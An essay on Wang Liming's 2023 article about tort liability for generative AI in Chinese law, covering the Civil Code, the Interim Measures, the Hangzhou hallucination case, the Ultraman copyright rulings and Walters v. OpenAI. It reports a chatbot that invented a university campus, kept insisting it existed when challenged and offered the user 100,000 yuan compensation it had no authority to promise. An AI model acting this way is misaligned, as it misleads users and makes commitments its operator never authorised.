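# Wang Liming on Legal Responses to Infringement by Generative AI

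## Wang Liming's 2023 article and the law it works with

*生成式人工智能侵权的法律应对* (Legal Responses to Infringement by Generative AI) is an article by the Chinese civil-law scholar Wang Liming (王利明). It appeared in the fifth issue of 2023 of 中国应用法学, a journal of applied law, less than a year after OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a user's prompt. "Infringement" translates 侵权, which is roughly what English-speaking lawyers call a tort, a wrong against another person's protected rights for which a court may order compensation. Wang asks who should be liable when such a system harms someone, and under what standard.

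Wang is a professor at Renmin University of China in Beijing, where he received his doctorate in 1990, was dean of the law school from 2005 to 2009 and also served as a vice president of the university. He took part in drafting the Civil Code, China's code of private law, which has been in force since 2021. He is best known for a dispute during the drafting over where the code should put personality rights, which are rights in one's own person, such as name, likeness, reputation and privacy. Wang wanted a separate book for them, while Liang Huixing, the other leading civil-law scholar of that generation, wanted them kept among the general provisions on natural persons. The legislature sided with Wang and gave personality rights their own book. The code also has a book on tort liability, and a person defamed by a chatbot can draw on both.

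The 2023 article is among the early Chinese writing on the subject. Cheng Xiao (程啸, 2026), a professor at Tsinghua University, lists it with two other articles from the same year as representative work on liability, harm, fault and causation. The list appears in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, a study of defamation by generative AI. Cheng cites the article as a whole, without singling out an argument, and adds that he had seen no study devoted to reputation. Wang has returned to the topic at least twice. A 2025 article in 中国法律评论 deals, judging by its title, with the basis of liability and the finding of fault. Wang's *再论生成式人工智能的侵权风险及其应对* (2026) revisits the risks of infringement, in a group of papers on the Civil Code and AI that he convened for the journal 广东社会科学.

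China had no AI statute when Wang wrote and still has none. The Supreme People's Court (最高人民法院, 2026) said in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* that this was why it drew its new guidance on AI disputes from the Civil Code, the Personal Information Protection Law and other existing laws. Anyone seeking damages for a chatbot's output therefore has to use provisions that legislators wrote for other kinds of defendants.

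### The tools in the codes

Suppose a chatbot tells a customer that a named restaurant failed its hygiene inspection, when it had passed. The owner wants compensation from the provider, meaning the organisation or person that offers the service to the public, including through a programming interface. Cheng points out that the provider may have developed the model or only operate someone else's.

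The starting point is the first paragraph of Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which makes a person liable for damage caused by infringing another's civil rights and interests through fault. The rights holder has to prove an infringing act, damage, a causal link between the two, and fault, which means either intention or negligence. Fault is usually the hardest to prove in generative AI cases, because the rights holder cannot see what the provider trained the model on or what filters it ran. Chinese law has two other standards that avoid this difficulty. Under presumed fault, the defendant is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault, and under strict liability, fault does not matter. *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, by the lawyer Sarah Zhao, explains that both apply only where a law specifically provides for them. A judge therefore cannot switch to either standard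 just because the harm is serious or the technology is opaque.

Product liability is one area where the law does provide for liability without proof of fault. Under Article 1202, a producer is liable for damage that a defect in its product causes. The restaurant owner would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product and that a false sentence is a defect in it. Cases involving hardware are easier. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, Xu Wei (徐伟, 2026) observes that product liability generally governs when generative AI is built into a physical device, such as a humanoid robot, and the device causes harm. He therefore leaves such cases out of his account of generative AI. For a system that only produces text, the choice between fault and strict liability is disputed, as discussed in the next section.

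Articles 1195 to 1197 of the code address an earlier technology, the online platform. Suppose the customer posts the false sentence on a review site. The site did not write it, and the law does not require the site to check every post in advance. Under the notice rule (Articles 1195 and 1196), the owner sends the site a notice with her identity and preliminary evidence. The site must forward the notice to the customer and take necessary measures, such as deleting the post or blocking access to it. The customer can respond with a declaration that there was no infringement, which the site forwards to the owner. The site must then lift the measures unless she complains to the authorities or sues within a reasonable time. A site that fails to act promptly on a valid notice shares liability with the customer, but only for the additional harm. If 1,000 people had read the post before the site should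 have removed it and 400 more read it afterwards, the site shares liability only for the harm from those 400 later readers. The knowledge rule (Article 1197) is harsher. A site that knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing is jointly liable with the user, even if it received no notice.

Cheng describes these rules as a compromise between protecting rights and leaving people free to act. They spare platforms from screening so heavy that it would prevent internet services from developing. He also stresses that the rules assume someone else made the content and the service merely carried or stored it. A chatbot's answer fits that assumption badly, since no user wrote the sentence about the hygiene inspection. Whether the rules still protect the provider depends on whose words the answer is.

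Article 998, in the book on personality rights, works quite differently from Article 1165. For every personality right except life, body and health, the court must consider the occupations of the two parties, the reach of the effects, the degree of fault, and the purpose, manner and consequences of the act. For example, a false sentence weighs more when thousands of users receive it than when one does. A strong showing on one factor can make up for a weak one on another, and no single missing factor defeats the claim, so Cheng and others speak of a "dynamic system".

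Zhu Xiaofeng (朱晓峰, 2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, counts the conflict between provisions among the obstacles to deciding such cases, since Article 1165 requires set elements while Article 998 requires a weighing of interests. The difference could decide a case like the restaurant's, because a single wrong answer to one customer might satisfy every element of Article 1165 and still look trivial when a court weighs its reach under Article 998.

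The last tool, Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law, is outside the Civil Code. It presumes fault, so a processor is liable for damage from processing personal information unless it proves that it was not at fault. A processor is an organisation or individual that decides for itself why and how to handle the information. Damages are based on the victim's loss or the processor's gain, and if neither is easy to establish, the court sets a sum according to the circumstances. The burden of proof can therefore depend on whether a chatbot's statement counts as processing personal information. If the chatbot says that the restaurant failed its inspection, the claimant must prove negligence. If it says that the owner, by name, has a criminal record, she may be able to argue that the provider was processing her personal information, and the provider would then have to prove that it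 was not at fault. Zhu accepts this split, with presumed fault for defendants who infringe as processors of personal information and ordinary fault for everyone else.

### From the April draft to the July Measures

None of those provisions specifies what a careful AI company does. Chinese lawyers look for that in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which came into force on 15 August 2023, shortly before Wang's article appeared.

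The first version was much stricter. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency that polices online content, published a draft and took comments until 10 May. In *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, Kawashima Fujio (川島富士雄, 2025) studies how China balances regulation against innovation. He thinks the agency's main concern is managing public opinion, and that this shaped the draft more than any wish to foster a domestic industry. Seven bodies, including the state planning commission and the ministries for science and for industry, issued the final text on 10 July. Kawashima calls this version an abrupt turn towards innovation.

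Some of the changes concerned scope and tone. The draft had covered research and development as well as use. The Measures cover only services to the public in mainland China, and they expressly exclude companies, universities and research institutes that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. Someone could still bring a claim over a firm's internal tool under the Civil Code, but could not rely on the Measures. The drafters added the Science and Technology Progress Law to the statutes the Measures are based on, along with a principle that development and security both matter. They also reduced what providers must tell users about data sources and algorithms. They removed the duty to make users identify themselves, but the Cybersecurity Law contains a similar duty, and Kawashima reports doubts about whether the deletion changed anything.

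The changes in wording matter more for a lawsuit. Article 7 of the draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were true, accurate, objective and diverse, while the July text requires them to take effective measures to improve the data in those respects. Article 4 changed in a similar way. The draft required outputs to be true and accurate, while the July text calls for effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable. Under the draft's wording, a provider would be in breach as soon as something false turned up, but under the July text it is in breach only if its measures fell short. To decide that, a court has to look at what the company did and what it could have done, which is already close to an inquiry into negligence.

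The softening was only partial, because Article 4 still imposes duties that depend on the result. It forbids generating false and harmful information that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, and it requires both providers and users not to infringe other people's reputation, likeness, privacy or other personality rights.

The remaining duties that matter in court are more concrete, and the restaurant owner's lawyer could ask how the provider met each one. Article 7 requires the provider to use training data from lawful sources, to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information, and to take steps to improve the data's quality. Article 8 covers the work of annotators, who tag or grade examples from which the model learns. The provider must give them clear, specific and workable rules, assess the quality of their work and spot-check its accuracy. Cheng stresses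 this step, arguing that careless or prejudiced labels build the risk of infringement into the model before anyone uses it.

Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by further training the model or similar means, and report to the authorities. The April draft set a three-month limit for that retraining, but the July text has no deadline. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict or end the service, keep records and report. Article 15 also requires providers to offer an accessible way to complain, publish the procedure with time limits for a reply, and handle complaints promptly. This is probably the most useful duty in the Measures for a claimant, because a complaint leaves a dated record of what the provider knew.

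Article 9 makes providers responsible as processors where personal information is involved, which brings in the presumption of fault in Article 69. It also gives them the responsibility of a "content producer". Scholars disagree about this phrase, which matters most for false statements about people.

### What a breach of the Measures proves

The Measures are an administrative rule. If a provider breaks them, the authorities can warn it, or order it to correct the violation or suspend the service, but the Measures give the injured person no right to damages. Zhao makes the same distinction about China's earlier AI rules in general, which work through filings, security assessments and labelling and leave private disputes to other law. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2009 provisions on citing law in judgments, a civil court decides on the basis of statutes and judicial interpretations, and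 may use a ministry's rule in its reasoning after checking that the rule is lawful and valid. So the restaurant owner sues under Article 1165 and uses the Measures as evidence of the care that a provider owed her.

The strength of that evidence remains open. Cheng would have courts treat the breach of a legal duty as negligence in itself. Where no specific duty exists, or where the provider has met it, the court would still assess fault on the facts of the case, using the factors in Article 998 and judging by the state of the technology when the harm occurred.

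Treating breach of a duty as negligence works well for Articles 8, 14 and 15, where a court can establish whether the provider had labelling rules or answered a complaint. It works less well for Article 4, which requires the provider not to infringe anyone's reputation. Every defamatory answer would then be negligent, and fault liability would be close to strict liability. Cheng can hardly intend that, given how much he allows for the limits of current technology. Courts should probably read Article 4 as a statement of the aim and look for the breach in the articles that require specific actions.

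Zhang Xinbao (张新宝, 2024), a colleague of Wang's at Renmin, considers the provider's position in *生成式人工智能训练语料的个人信息保护研究*, which is about personal information in training data. He wants administrative supervision to provide most of the protection. If someone still suffers damage, the provider should be able to argue that it was not at fault because it met the regulators' requirements. This defence would help providers a great deal under Article 69, since they carry the burden of proof and compliance records might discharge it. Under Cheng's approach to defamation, the same records would only move the argument to the next stage.

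Zhang and Cheng disagree less than they seem to where the duty is to take "effective measures". To decide whether a company complied with Article 7, a court must ask whether its measures were good enough, which is already a question about negligence. The disagreement matters for duties that a provider can meet by completing specific steps. A company may have published its complaints procedure and replied within its own deadline while its chatbot still tells customers about the failed inspection. Zhang's defence could end the owner's case there if a court extended it beyond personal information, whereas Cheng would still let her argue that a careful provider would have done more.

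## A chatbot's wrong answer: must the provider be at fault?

The first Chinese judgment on this question concerned a chatbot's false answer about a university. On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang (梁某) asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to the university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it generated further replies that the campus existed, along with an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan if the content was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after he supplied the university's own admissions information, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the company that had developed the model and ran the app there, claiming 9,999 yuan. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an, 宋朵云, 吴永安, 2026) gives the fullest account of the case. The "hallucination" (幻觉) in its title is a fluent but false statement generated by a model.

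The court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), a summary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025 and reports that the court announced on 29 December that the judgment had already taken effect. The January 2026 date given by Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, therefore cannot be right.

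### The promise of 100,000 yuan

Liang argued that the company owed him money because its chatbot had promised it. Under Chinese law a promise binds only if someone has made a declaration of intent, which means outwardly expressing the will to create a legal effect. The court held that an AI system cannot make one, because only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations have civil status. For the same reason, the chatbot cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.

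The remaining possibility was that the words were the company's own. The court found no sign that the company had used the model to set or communicate an offer of compensation, or had ever indicated that it would honor whatever the model generated. Neither ordinary social understanding nor business practice made it reasonable for Liang to rely on a randomly generated sentence.

These last reasons depend on the facts. A shop that tells customers to settle refunds through its chatbot is using the model to convey its own decisions, so it could hardly cite this judgment to avoid paying a refund the chatbot approved.

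### Service or product

Without a contract, Liang had to rely on tort law, and the court had to decide whether he must prove fault. It classified the app as a service, the term the Interim Measures use, rather than a product under the Product Quality Law. It therefore applied ordinary fault liability under Article 1165 of the Civil Code.

The court gave several reasons for refusing to apply product liability. A general-purpose chatbot has no specific use to measure it against. There is no workable quality test for its answers, since nobody can inspect in advance everything it might say. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model generates. The answers are not usually highly dangerous, and liability without fault might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

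The argument about danger is the weakest of these. The Civil Code has a separate strict liability rule for highly dangerous activities, such as handling explosives. Product liability has never depended on that degree of danger and covers products as ordinary as a badly wired lamp.

The point about control is more serious, but Cheng disputes its premise in his study of defamation. He argues that providers have real technical control over output because they choose the training data, labels, algorithm and training goals, which shape what the model tends to produce. He still favors fault liability because providers cannot decide each sentence. This seems the better reason for the court's result. A company can know that its chatbot will invent something in a certain share of answers without knowing that it will invent a campus for Liang.

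Xiao Wan (肖芄), who heads the court's cross-border trade division, defended the choice in a comment that Song and Wu published with their report. Xiao thinks that heavy liability at an early stage could discourage innovation, and that fault liability lets judges revise the standard of care case by case as the technology changes.

Product liability might not have helped Liang much anyway. Article 41 of the Product Quality Law covers personal injury and damage to property other than the defective product, so it would not cover a missed application or a wasted afternoon. It also excuses a producer who proves that the science of the day could not have revealed the defect, but that defence would probably fail because everyone in the industry knows that chatbots hallucinate. Product liability would therefore be harsh on a provider whose chatbot gave dangerous advice about a medicine, but would do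 little for a user who only lost money.

### What care the company owed

Liang said that the false answer had made him miss a chance to apply and spend time and money checking facts and pursuing his rights. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without harm to a person, property or another protected right such as reputation. If the answer had infringed one of those rights, the court could have treated the infringement itself as a sign of unlawful conduct. Because it had not, the court could find the conduct unlawful only if the company had breached a duty of care.

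The court divided that duty into three parts. First, a provider has a strict duty to review for toxic, harmful or illegal content that the law prohibits. Second, it must tell users plainly that answers may be wrong, put this notice where they will see it, and warn them immediately when important interests are at stake. Third, it must use the technical measures common in its industry to improve accuracy in general, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and uses them to compose its answer.

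The company passed. It had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently in the interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation. CTILS adds that the company had completed the required government filings and security assessments and had produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court considered it technically unrealistic to check every answer when the questions are so numerous and unpredictable. It would expect more of services in medicine, psychological counselling or emotional companionship.

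It is unclear whether the general notices were enough. According to *如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元*, on the news site 环球网, Liang was the elder brother of a candidate in the national university entrance examination. Choosing where to apply matters a great deal to Chinese families, so he could have argued that admissions questions called for a separate, immediate warning. CTILS describes the duty to give such a warning more narrowly, as covering professional questions about personal or property safety, which would exclude university applications.

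The claim also failed on two other grounds, either of which would have defeated it even if the company had been careless. Liang had no evidence that he had missed an application or incurred the costs he described, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected any decision about where to apply.

### Wang's test of fault

Wang's contribution is clearest on how to judge negligence. Cheng applies a two-step test to defamation, citing Wang's 2025 article in 中国法律评论 in support. A court first looks for a breach of a legal duty, then considers the facts of the case. Legal duties come first because the legislature already weighed the competing interests when it set them. The standard at the second step is the "existing technical level" (现有技术水平).

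Such a test is relevant only if the provider's fault matters, so it places Wang on the side of fault liability for damages. Cheng does not cite Wang on the choice between fault and product liability, and the Hangzhou court's reasons should not be attributed to Wang. Like Cheng, the court described a "dynamic system" of duties, but the phrase is common among Chinese civil lawyers, so it does not show that the judges took the idea from Wang.

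On the Hangzhou facts, the first step would be to check whether the company had taken effective measures to improve accuracy, labelled its output and completed its filings, all of which it had done. The second would be to consider whether a provider using the methods available in June 2025 could have prevented the chatbot from inventing the campus. If no known method removes such errors, a provider is not negligent merely because one occurs. But the standard rises as methods improve, so an error that was excusable in 2023 may amount to negligence a few years later.

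Cheng applies the test to web search in a way that could have made the Hangzhou case harder for the company. When web search is off, the model answers from its own parameters, and Cheng thinks courts should allow for the difficulty of eliminating hallucinations. When search is on, he treats the provider somewhat like a republisher with a duty of reasonable verification. The provider meets that duty if it gives a genuine link to a page that supports the claim, even if the page is wrong. An invented link, or a claim that appears in no accessible source, is evidence of negligence. Cheng wrote this about defamation, but the same reasoning applies to the Hangzhou case. If the app had searched the web before answering Liang, and no page mentioned the campus, the retrieval system would have been the best evidence against the company, although in the actual case it counted in the company's favour.

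"Existing technical level" can also be read in two ways. The Hangzhou court looked to common industry practice and, CTILS reports, wanted reliability to reach the market average. If every provider omitted a cheap check, each of them would meet that standard. In a copyright case that Cheng quotes, judges in Hangzhou also considered the feasibility and cost of an alternative design that would have avoided the harm. A claimant could then show that a better design was available even though competitors had not adopted it. Wang's test would protect users considerably better on this second reading.

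Cheng distinguishes a duty to take proper steps from a duty to achieve a result, and cites Wang's 2018 book on the law of obligations for the point that liability requires fault under the first but is strict under the second. The duty of accuracy is of the first kind. In his comment on the Hangzhou judgment, however, Cheng places illegal content under the second, so that the provider is at fault as soon as the model generates it. The court would still call this fault liability, even though the provider would be liable however much care it took.

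### Ultraman, and who has to prove what

In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court had ruled against a provider. The defendant ran a website that offered chat and image generation, and prompts about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, produced pictures substantially similar to the protected character. The court ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan. As Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, explain, the court measured the provider's care by three precautions, all of which it found missing:

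- a way for people to complain or report infringement
- a warning to users about the risks
- a prominent label on AI-generated content

Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, present this case as a possible example of strict liability. The court found infringement without considering what the provider knew or could control, or what part the user played. But they note that the court took fault into account in assessing damages, so "strict liability" is too strong a label for the case as a whole. Fault is required for compensation but not for an order to stop infringing. Cheng describes the same division for reputation, where a person can demand that the infringement stop without proving fault or damage.

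The two judgments therefore conflict less than they seem to. Copying a protected picture invades a recognised right, whereas Liang alleged only a financial loss, so the Hangzhou court had to find a breach of duty before it could hold the company's conduct unlawful. The Hangzhou company also had the kind of precautionary notices that the Guangzhou one lacked.

Those precautions were more closely connected to the harm in Hangzhou. A notice that answers may be wrong gives the user a reason to check them, but a label on a picture of Ultraman does nothing to prevent the copying. A filter on prompts would have been more relevant. The Guangzhou list shows that the provider was careless, but it explains less convincingly why the infringement happened. Jiang and Wu say that the court's focus on the duty of care moved the burden of proving causation to the defendant, which may be why the weak link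 to the infringement did not matter.

In the second Ultraman dispute, users uploaded pictures of the character and trained small add-on models to reproduce it. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court decided the case on 25 September 2024. Ran and colleagues explain that the court declined to hold the platform directly liable because users had chosen the content and the platform had not uploaded or published it. The court then considered whether the platform was at fault for helping them, weighing the type of service, the fame of the character, how obvious the infringement was and how far it might spread, the platform's business model and the steps it had taken to prevent infringement. It found that the platform had not taken reasonable care and held it liable for contributory infringement.

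The wording of the test in the Hangzhou copyright litigation matters for the burden of proof. Under ordinary fault liability, the claimant must prove negligence. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* also stresses this in reporting Liang's defeat. Yet in the passage that Cheng quotes, the judges treat a provider as careful when it can show that it took the measures appropriate to the technology of the time. In Liang's case, too, the company produced the evidence of its safeguards. A provider that offers no evidence of its precautions therefore runs a real risk of losing, even where the law formally leaves the burden with the claimant.

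### The rival rules on the same facts

Some hallucinations are unavoidable, and the best argument for strict liability is that providers can spread the cost of them over all their customers. A provider cannot predict which user will receive a false answer, but it can measure how often its model gives one and price the service accordingly. Under fault liability, if providers take due care, the few users who are harmed bear the whole cost. Proving fault is also a problem, because it makes no sense to hire an expert on language models to recover 9,999 yuan.

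Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, replies that calling an activity "high-risk" does not by itself justify strict liability. Wu prefers fault-based liability because it lets a court examine the conduct of everyone involved. This is a fair answer to arguments based only on danger, but it does not address the argument about spreading losses. A more practical objection to strict liability is that providers who had to pay for every harmful error would probably refuse many questions, and users who check what they read would lose useful answers. Smaller awards would reduce that effect. Xu argues for modest damages where generative AI infringes personality rights, since a single conversation usually reaches few people.

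Presumed fault is a compromise. Yang Meng (2025), in *生成式人工智能侵权责任认定路径探析*, would apply it where the user is blameless, so that the provider must prove its technical compliance. Expert drafts of a Chinese AI law offer a broad version covering all AI and a narrow one covering only critical AI. A general chatbot that answers questions about universities would presumably fall outside the narrow version, so Liang would again have to prove negligence.

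He would lose his actual case under any of these rules because he proved no loss. Suppose instead that his family had paid a non-refundable deposit of 9,999 yuan on a flat near the invented campus because of the answer, and could prove it. The outcome would then depend on which rule applied and on the evidence about the company's precautions.

| Rule | Liang's actual case | Deposit lost, company proves proper precautions | Deposit lost, no evidence about precautions |
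|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Company wins | Company wins | Company wins |
| Presumed fault | Company wins | Company wins | Family wins |
| Strict liability | Company wins | Family wins | Family wins |
| Product liability | Company wins | Company probably wins | Company probably wins |

Even if the family wins, they might recover only part of the deposit, because the app had shown them a warning that its answers could be wrong and they could have checked the university's website.

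Fault and presumed fault give different results only when nobody produces evidence of what the company did. Wu would address this lack of evidence by making providers more transparent and requiring them to disclose evidence in court, while keeping presumptions of fault narrow. Disclosure should work well in a large claim, where the claimant can afford to pay someone to study the records. For a claim the size of Liang's, a presumption is more useful, because a family that obtains the company's logs still has to pay someone to interpret them.

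## A false statement about a person: whose words are they?

In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a complaint from an American lawsuit. According to the summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host and gun-rights advocate, of fraud and embezzlement, but the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters says that in the invented case Alan Gottlieb was suing him for embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation on 5 June 2023 and lost.

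Cheng mistakenly attributes the decision to the federal district court in Atlanta. Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court, a Georgia state court, ruled on 19 May 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports. OpenAI had removed the case to federal court early on, which probably explains the federal docket number that Cheng cites.

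Cason granted summary judgment, so there was no trial. Gibson Dunn, one of the firms that acted for OpenAI, says Walters could not establish a defamatory meaning, prove even negligence, or recover any damages. On meaning, Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the judge considered how a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would have understood the summary. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT's warning to users that it sometimes gives inaccurate information counted against Walters, as did the journalist's admission that he had not believed the accusation.

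### The same facts in a Chinese court

Article 1024 of the Civil Code defines reputation as society's assessment of a person's character, standing, talent and credit. A falsehood can lower that assessment only if someone other than its subject learns of it, but one person is enough. Cheng cites Wang's 2018 book on personality rights among the authorities for this rule. The journalist who saw the output about Walters would satisfy it. Cheng mistakenly supposes that only Walters saw the output, and uses the case to introduce the problem of a chatbot that defames its own user.

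Cheng's other example fits better. Suppose Zhang asks a chatbot whether an actor named Li has been punished for tax evasion, and it wrongly answers yes. The provider has published the falsehood to Zhang. If Li asks the same question and gets the same answer, Cheng would generally find no publication, because nobody else has seen it. He makes an exception if others have learned of the answer or are quite likely to, for instance because the subject is a prominent public figure. Li cannot create a claim by sharing the answer himself.

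Some American scholars, including Eugene Volokh, would count even Li's own chat as publication, since the program is open to everyone and could repeat the falsehood to other users. Cheng replies that answers vary with the prompt and that developers keep changing the system. For privacy, Xu takes the broader view that a private fact revealed by the chatbot is publicly disseminated, because anyone can talk to it. He thinks the number of times the fact appeared affects only the size of the harm.

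A claimant could test which view fits the case. If Li asks the question from 20 new accounts and gets the tax story on 19 of them, other people who ask about him will probably see it too, and Cheng's exception should apply even if Li is not famous. If he gets it on only one, Cheng's general rule seems right.

The wording of the prompt also matters, because defamation requires a false statement of fact or an insulting opinion. Cheng borrows four prompts about a man called Brian Lee from the American scholars Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley. A user might ask what the chatbot knows about Lee, or what crimes he has committed. If the chatbot invents a robbery, it makes a false statement of fact. If the user asks for a story in which Lee commits a robbery, the user knows that the result is fiction, so the provider has defamed nobody. A request for facts to support the claim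 that Lee committed a robbery on a particular night is harder to classify, because it may look like a request for a story or come from a user who believes the claim. The journalist's request for a summary clearly called for facts.

Xu would give accuracy warnings less weight than the Georgia court did. He thinks a falsehood damages a reputation only to the extent that users believe it, and that a warning in the chat window or the user agreement gives them a reason not to. But he expects people to trust chatbots more as the answers improve. He would therefore treat the false output as preliminary evidence of damage and leave the provider to prove there was none.

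OpenAI could have proved it with the journalist's admission. A provider with only a standard warning should find it harder to prove. The same warning accompanies true and false answers, so it does not help a reader decide which to doubt. If it were enough on its own, no chatbot that displayed it could defame anyone. The Hangzhou court had better reason to give weight to the warnings in the case of the invented campus. The person complaining there was the user, who had seen the warnings and could check the answer, whereas someone in Walters's position is not part of the conversation.

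Walters would probably have lost his claim for damages in China too, since the story's only known reader did not believe it. If the reader had believed it, the outcome would have depended on whether the provider was at fault, and a claimant can win on that question. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court held a provider liable, without imposing strict liability, for false generated information that harmed an individual's reputation.

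### Speaker or intermediary

A provider can be at fault before anyone complains only if the law treats it as more than a carrier of other people's words. Cheng first rules out the chatbot as the speaker, because it has no legal personality and no property to pay damages with. The dispute is over whether the provider made the statement or transmitted it.

American lawyers argue about this under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Cheng summarizes the debate. Those who favor immunity for chatbots argue that a model recombines other people's material in response to a prompt, and compare it to a library or a newsstand. Volokh and others reply that someone who assembles a libel by copying individual words from other people's pages has still written it. They add that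 under Section 230 the victim can normally still sue the author of the post, but could have nobody to sue if chatbots were immune.

That last argument also works against applying the Chinese notice rule to chatbots. The journalist who asked for a summary did nothing wrong, so OpenAI would have no infringing user to share liability with.

Zhou Xuefeng (周学峰) argued in 2023 that users neither create nor publish a language model's output, and that the law should treat this output as the provider's own information. Cheng agrees, because the provider has technical control over the output and a legal duty to prevent false and harmful content. The duty is the weaker reason, because a review site also has a duty to act on unlawful posts without being their author.

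Xu rejected the label in the same year. According to Cheng, Xu argued that a chatbot provider has less control over its output than an ordinary content provider, and that Chinese legislation has so few rules on content providers that the classification would needlessly disrupt existing law. The lack of special rules does not seem a serious obstacle, since Article 1165 already covers anyone who harms another through fault. The point about control is stronger, but a court can consider the provider's limited control when deciding whether it was negligent, as Cheng proposes.

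Xu rejects the label, but he is not lenient towards providers. In his study of damages, he cites Wang's 2023 article as an example of the argument for fault liability and one of his own articles as an example of the argument for liability without fault.

This citation is the most direct evidence of what Wang argued in 2023, but it does not settle whether he would classify a provider as a speaker or an intermediary. Either could be at fault, a speaker for failing to prevent a falsehood and an intermediary for failing to act once it knows of one. Neither Xu nor Cheng cites Wang on who the speaker is or on the notice rule. The two-step test that Cheng supports with Wang's 2025 article suggests that a provider can be negligent before it receives a complaint, because the test depends on what the technology of the time could have prevented. That position is closer to Cheng's view than to a pure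 notice rule, though Wang could hold it without calling the provider the author.

Other positions fall in between. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible in principle for unlawful autocomplete suggestions, but, as Cheng reports, usually only if it failed to review them after a complaint. Yang Xianbin (杨显滨, 2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, treats the provider as both content producer and platform manager, which would normally have only supplementary liability, behind the main wrongdoer, but would be jointly liable if it knew or should have known of the infringement. This approach works when a user sets out to defame someone, but works badly when a chatbot invents an accusation in reply to an innocent question, because then there is no main wrongdoer.

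The provider looks more like an intermediary when the user supplies the accusation. Wang Chongmin and Gu Jiayuan (王崇敏, 顾佳媛, 2026), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者避风港规则的类型化重构*, would vary the notice rule by type of output and treat text that barely changes the user's input as a separate category. A false story about Walters that a user types in and asks the model to correct for grammar would fall into that category. Cheng would make the provider jointly liable in such a case if it knew or should have known what the user was doing and did not stop it. He relies on Article 1169, which covers assisting a wrong, but the result is much the same as under the knowledge rule.

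### What Article 9 decides

The Interim Measures seem to support both sides. Article 22 defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI services, while Article 9 requires the provider to bear the responsibility of a "producer of online information content" (网络信息内容生产者) in accordance with law. Xiong Qi (熊琦, 2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, traces the phrase to 2020 rules on managing online content, which define such a producer as anyone who makes, copies or publishes that content.

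Xiong thinks courts cannot use this language to decide who is liable for copyright infringement, because the Measures are public law. Courts should instead look at what the provider actually did and apply private law. Xiong concludes that the provider is still a service provider subject to the notice rule.

His reasoning about Article 9 also makes sense for claims about reputation. The article establishes whom regulators should hold responsible for unlawful content, and the words "in accordance with law" leave the conditions of liability to other provisions. Article 22 gives the other side little support either. Xiong notes that the Civil Code uses "network service provider" for platforms that supply content directly as well as for those that carry other people's content, so a company can be a service provider and still be the speaker. Cheng bases his argument on the more specific duties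 in Articles 4, 7, 8 and 14 rather than on Article 9.

### A notice with no post to delete

Xu (2024), in *论通知规则在生成式人工智能侵权中的适用*, reads the notice rule as a ground of liability rather than an exemption from it. He therefore applies it directly to chatbots. Xiong, writing about copyright, would instead apply the existing rules for storage and search services by analogy. Xu's reading narrows his disagreement with Cheng, who denies only that a provider can use the rule to avoid liability.

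They would still reach different results for harm that occurs before a provider receives a notice, because Xu thinks the provider is usually not at fault then. Suppose ChatGPT had told the embezzlement story to ten users before Walters complained and to three more after OpenAI should have acted. Under the notice rule alone, OpenAI would be liable only for the harm from the last three conversations. Under Cheng's approach, it would be liable for the harm from all thirteen if a careful provider could have prevented the error from the start.

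A notice to a review site can link to the post, but a chat usually has no public address, so Xu would accept conversation records and screenshots. Xu would also let someone other than the victim send the notice, so the journalist could have notified OpenAI himself. Wang Ying (王滢, 2025), in *《民法典》第1195条(“通知—删除”规则)评注*, explains that how quickly a service must act depends partly on how precise the notice is and how certain the infringement is. Walters would therefore do best to send the full conversation and the real complaint, which would show at once that the accusation was invented.

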